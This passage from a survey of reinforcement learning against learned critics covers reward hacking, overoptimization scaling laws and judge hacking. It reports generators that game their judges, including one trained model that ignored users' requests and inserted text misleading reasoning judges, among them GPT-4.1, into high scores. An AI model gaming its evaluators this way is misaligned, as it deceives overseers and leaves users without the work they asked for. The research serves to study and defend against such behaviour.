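Multiple choice can also encourage shortcuts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared training on problems that asked for a mathematical expression with training on similar problems that listed possible answers. The model trained on multiple choice averaged 25.2% across all the benchmarks, while the other averaged 31.8%. It was worse even on multiple-choice tests, probably because it had learned to work backward from the options. Preference questions don't contain a solution to work backward from, but a critic can still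 look for superficial differences between the two answers.

A critic can be trained on recorded outcomes instead of recorded preferences. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used GRPO to train a judge to predict which of two items the research community received better, then used the judge's comparisons to train a generator. The judge's verdicts are easy to check against the recorded outcomes, but like citations, they partly measure popularity.

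### Reports of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI

In 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on a "universal verifier", which automatically rates a model's answers even on subjective tasks such as creative writing, and that the OpenAI model that had just achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad used it. According to the article, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had suggested that the reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence. Palazzolo and Woo reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help OpenAI overcome its difficulties with GPT-5. Other accounts described the verifier as a language model that researches another model's answers in various sources and grades them, but said the technical details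 were unclear.

Tworek was suggesting what the system might lead to, not confirming how it works or how accurate it is. The opening of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists writing among the model's strengths, alongside coding, mathematics and health, without attributing any of them to a verifier.

The Decoder's description of the verifier is plausible, since other groups have published critics that use tools, and DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a trained critic can supply useful rewards for proofs. But the olympiad result is evidence only about mathematics, and The Decoder gives no measurement of how well the verifier judges creative writing.

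## What happens when a generator is trained against a critic

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a critic's errors matter only when the candidates include an answer it misjudges. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has a certain flaw, and the critic always gives answers with that flaw its top score. With sixteen candidates, such an answer appears in about one request in 6,250, and using the critic doesn't raise that rate.

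Training the generator on the critic's scores can make a rare flaw common if the critic gives high scores to answers that contain it. A run that samples 256 answers per step for 300 steps produces about 77,000 answers, which gives it roughly an even chance of producing the flaw at least once. Training on the high score then makes similar answers more likely, so the flaw appears more often in later steps. This is reward hacking, which means raising a judge's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure.

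Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this mechanism to predict which error a generator would exploit first. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the generator already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. For example, if 2% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, a step with 256 answers rewards about three of them. Their 36 main runs used seven judges, some fine-tuned as verifiers and others only prompted. The generator exploited an error in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest product. The error that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

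This helps to explain why a more accurate verifier can be a worse source of rewards, as Huang and colleagues found in mathematics. On hard problems, generators exploited a fine-tuned verifier in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate prompted model it came from in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted some of the worthless answers far more often. No generator exploited a judge on easy problems. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a much larger advantage than it would on an easy problem.

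Lyu and colleagues made hacking easier than it would normally be by planting examples of these kinds of worthless answers in the generator's earlier training. They did this because the original generator gave such answers only 19 times in about 175,000. Without the planted examples, no hacking appeared within 300 steps.

### The overoptimization law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a generator is pushed toward higher scores. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its preferences as the ground truth and used them as labels to train smaller reward models, without reinforcement learning. They then optimized generators against the smaller models, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the large model.

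They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized outputs and the original generator's outputs. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as outputs that used to be rare become common. For best-of-N it follows from $N$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that a candidate outscores. For a random candidate, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of $N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If there are no ties, the divergence is

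$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 for $N = 4$ and 1.84 for $N = 16$. Relative to the original generator, the true quality of the selected answer follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reverses the gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

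| Candidates | Divergence | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these values, the peak is at about 43 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

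If the score is true quality plus random noise, choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. The noise therefore slows the rise in quality but can't cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words are padding. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell less.

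Under reinforcement learning, the formula becomes

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The two formulas can't be compared at the same $d$, because reinforcement learning uses much more divergence to reach the same score. The methods looked similar when compared at equal scores from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true quality. So training isn't necessarily worse than selection, but it's much easier to take too far. Reaching a divergence of 10 by selection takes 60,000 candidates per request. In training, each step starts from the generator the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

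*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, and that it follows the same curve.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeated this design with newer models. A strong prompted judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some learned by supervised training to give only a score. Others learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then training with GRPO. If $s$ is gpt-oss-120b's score and $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's, the GRPO reward was

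$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

with −1 for an unreadable score. This last stage mainly cut the share of malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%, so imitation did most of the work.

The judges then supplied the rewards for training three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Score-only judges eventually gave nearly perfect scores to the generators trained with them, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same generators rose and then collapsed. This happened at every judge size, although with larger judges gpt-oss-120b's scores peaked higher and collapsed later. Penalizing drift from the original generator did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

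Generators trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges ended with high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's final scores for the generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | Supervised | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | Supervised | 89.7 | Low |
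| 4B, reasoning | RL only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | RL only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitation, then RL | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Imitation, then RL | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed test poorly predicted how easily it could be hacked in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge but was much easier to hack. Reasoning without imitation didn't prevent hacking, and neither did rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request, although the rubrics improved agreement.

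The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The researchers made versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that imitated shorter reasoning. With about 43 tokens per judgment, hacking was severe. With about 200 tokens, it was milder, but the generators still fell short of those trained with the full version, which used about 980. The judge's size mattered too. Generators trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge improved and then declined.

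#### High scores for misleading answers

The high scores in these results came from misleading the reasoning judges, so they don't show that such judges are a solution. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a generator based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it consistently avoided doing what users asked and added text that misled the judge into approving. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that it discovered the trick around then. The judging instructions already warned about manipulation, and the researchers rewrote them several times to target this trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

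The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and judges the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing each answer with a baseline model's. On the creative-writing half of the benchmark, the small generator scored 89.6%, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the harder prompts, but another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Generators based on the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

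By the study's own measure, the reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking, and only reading the outputs revealed that they had not. Gao and colleagues had warned that their design captures errors in copying the ground truth but not errors in the ground truth itself. The small judges probably learned gpt-oss-120b's way of reasoning well enough to miss the same flaws. A second general judge checking the trained generator might have missed the problem too.

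#### Conflicting evidence from creative writing

Raychev and colleagues found that critics trained to reason usually produced worse generators than critics that gave only a verdict. They used story critics to train generators by online DPO, in which a critic compares two new answers at each step and the generator is trained to prefer the winner. The reasoning critics, trained by GRPO, had done better on fixed tests, but the verdict-only critics, trained by supervised learning, produced the better generator in seven of eight matched settings, according to the large judge that had supplied the labels. Generators trained with reasoning critics lost an average of 130 Elo points after their peak, compared with 60 for the others.

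Even with the same method, a more accurate critic did not always produce a better generator. One reasoning critic's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but training against the earlier version produced the better generator. Increasing the critic's size generally helped, even when the critic was already larger than the generator.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning critics on verdicts alone, without imitation, and the Qwen3 judges trained that way also failed. Their reference judge may also have favored the verdict-only critics, since it too gives only verdicts. Another model compared the best outputs from two of the settings and picked those from verdict-only critics in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from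 the best verdict-only generator began with the same line.

### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Hacking might depend mainly on how good the judge is, or on how far the generator's ability exceeds the judge's. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared the two explanations by training generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The judges were prompted models that saw no reference answer and replied yes or no without reasoning. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

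The table shows results for the smaller generator. AUC again measures how well each judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The last column shows how long the false acceptance rate took to rise 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted before training | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps to cover 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 14 |
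| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 13 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 17 |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers in the end. Across all 12 pairings of generator and judge, a higher AUC was associated with shallower hacking (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

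One comparison is evidence against the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller generator, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one. If the gap set the pace, the first judge's false acceptance rate should have risen no faster than the second's. But it covered half the distance to 100% in 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second. Across all 12 pairings, however, Wang could not separate the effects of judge ability and the gap on speed.

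The study also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their generators. It included only one judge smaller than its generator, and the two solved about the same share of problems. Kenton and colleagues studied a generator that soon overtook its judge, and found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster. This result fits either explanation, because weakening the judge also widens the gap between it and the generator.

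The wrong answers in Wang's study were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the generator correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. The generator's accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing with a judge. Training the larger generator on known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain from rewards based on either a judge or known answers.

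A judge whose errors a generator has learned to exploit in training is also less useful for choosing among that generator's answers. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 80% of the smaller generator's correct answers and 27% of its wrong ones, so acceptance roughly tripled the odds that an answer was correct. After training, it accepted 86% of the wrong ones. Even if it accepted every correct answer, acceptance would multiply the odds by only $1/0.86 \approx 1.16$. Anyone who trains a generator on a critic's scores should therefore measure the critic's accuracy again before using it for selection.

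#### Errors that do little harm

Some critic errors barely affect training. If a judge scores every answer one point too low, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the correct scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against seven flawed verifiers and used an exact verifier to score every output. Flaws that preserved the ranking of the answers were harmless, and in that experiment a language model judge had only flaws of this kind.

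Research on random errors is also fairly reassuring. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one group of studies in which reinforcement learning tolerates verifier noise, with error rates of up to 20% lowering validation reward by less than a point, and another in which it amplifies hacking. The two groups probably disagree largely because they examine different kinds of error. Random mistakes cancel out over many answers, as they did in Hou's experiment with reversed verdicts, but a generator can learn to produce an answer that the judge wrongly accepts every time.

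Most of these experiments used small generators. Gao and colleagues found that generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, but warned that their law might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge. The evidence on the most capable models is mostly impressions. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, for example, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives the opinion that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly.

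### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to block an error once somebody notices it. When Lyu and colleagues did this in four repeated runs, the generator exploited a different error each time. Limiting how far the generator can drift is not much better. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better quality for a given amount of drift. Stopping early can help, but it requires knowing when quality peaked, which takes the ground truth that the judge was supposed to replace.

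#### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

A stronger verifier delays reward hacking and makes it milder. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. The generator's quality peaked at step 200 with the weaker verifier but was still improving at the end of training with the stronger one. Even with the stronger verifier, the panel rejected some of the newly rewarded answers.

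Longer reasoning made the Qwen3 judges harder to hack, as measured by gpt-oss-120b, but the generators trained with them still learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b. Without the debate critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, their judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as training went on. The critic kept the verdicts accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy held near its peak. This stability may matter more than the two points the critic added to the generator's peak accuracy, because it makes the choice of when to stop training less important. With a weaker judge, letting the generator reply to the critic made up for the judge's weakness.

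#### Retraining the critic on new outputs

If the fall in quality comes from unfamiliar answers, labeling new outputs and retraining the critic should postpone it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

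$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the gain is 3.1 without retraining and 7.3 with four rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Retraining does not change the loss from random noise.

Continuing to train the critic alongside the generator helped in *RLAC*, and training it on the generator's own solutions helped slightly in RLLM. DeepSeekMath-V2 also retrained its verifier, but its published results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of retraining. None of these studies shows how many rounds of retraining a critic would need to stay ahead of a strong generator.

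#### Fresh human labels

New comparisons help more than extra training on old ones. Gao and colleagues found that four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, while four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were hardly better than chance.

But the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons when the divergence is at most $K$. Up to constants, the best achievable gain grows as

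$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

Once the number of comparisons limits the gain, further optimization can't help. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments fitted this pattern closely, though a formula using $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the tests covered best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, not actual training. The comparisons were collected in advance, so the result doesn't show how much labels on a generator's newest outputs would help.

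*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language-model experiment in which the verifier's rewards rose while correctness fell. The researchers then used correctness labels from audits of some of the responses to adjust the training updates, and correctness rose again. This is direct evidence that checking a sample can reverse reward hacking, at least where the auditors can tell which answers are correct. Misleading answers to open-ended requests are harder to audit because they can mislead the auditor too.
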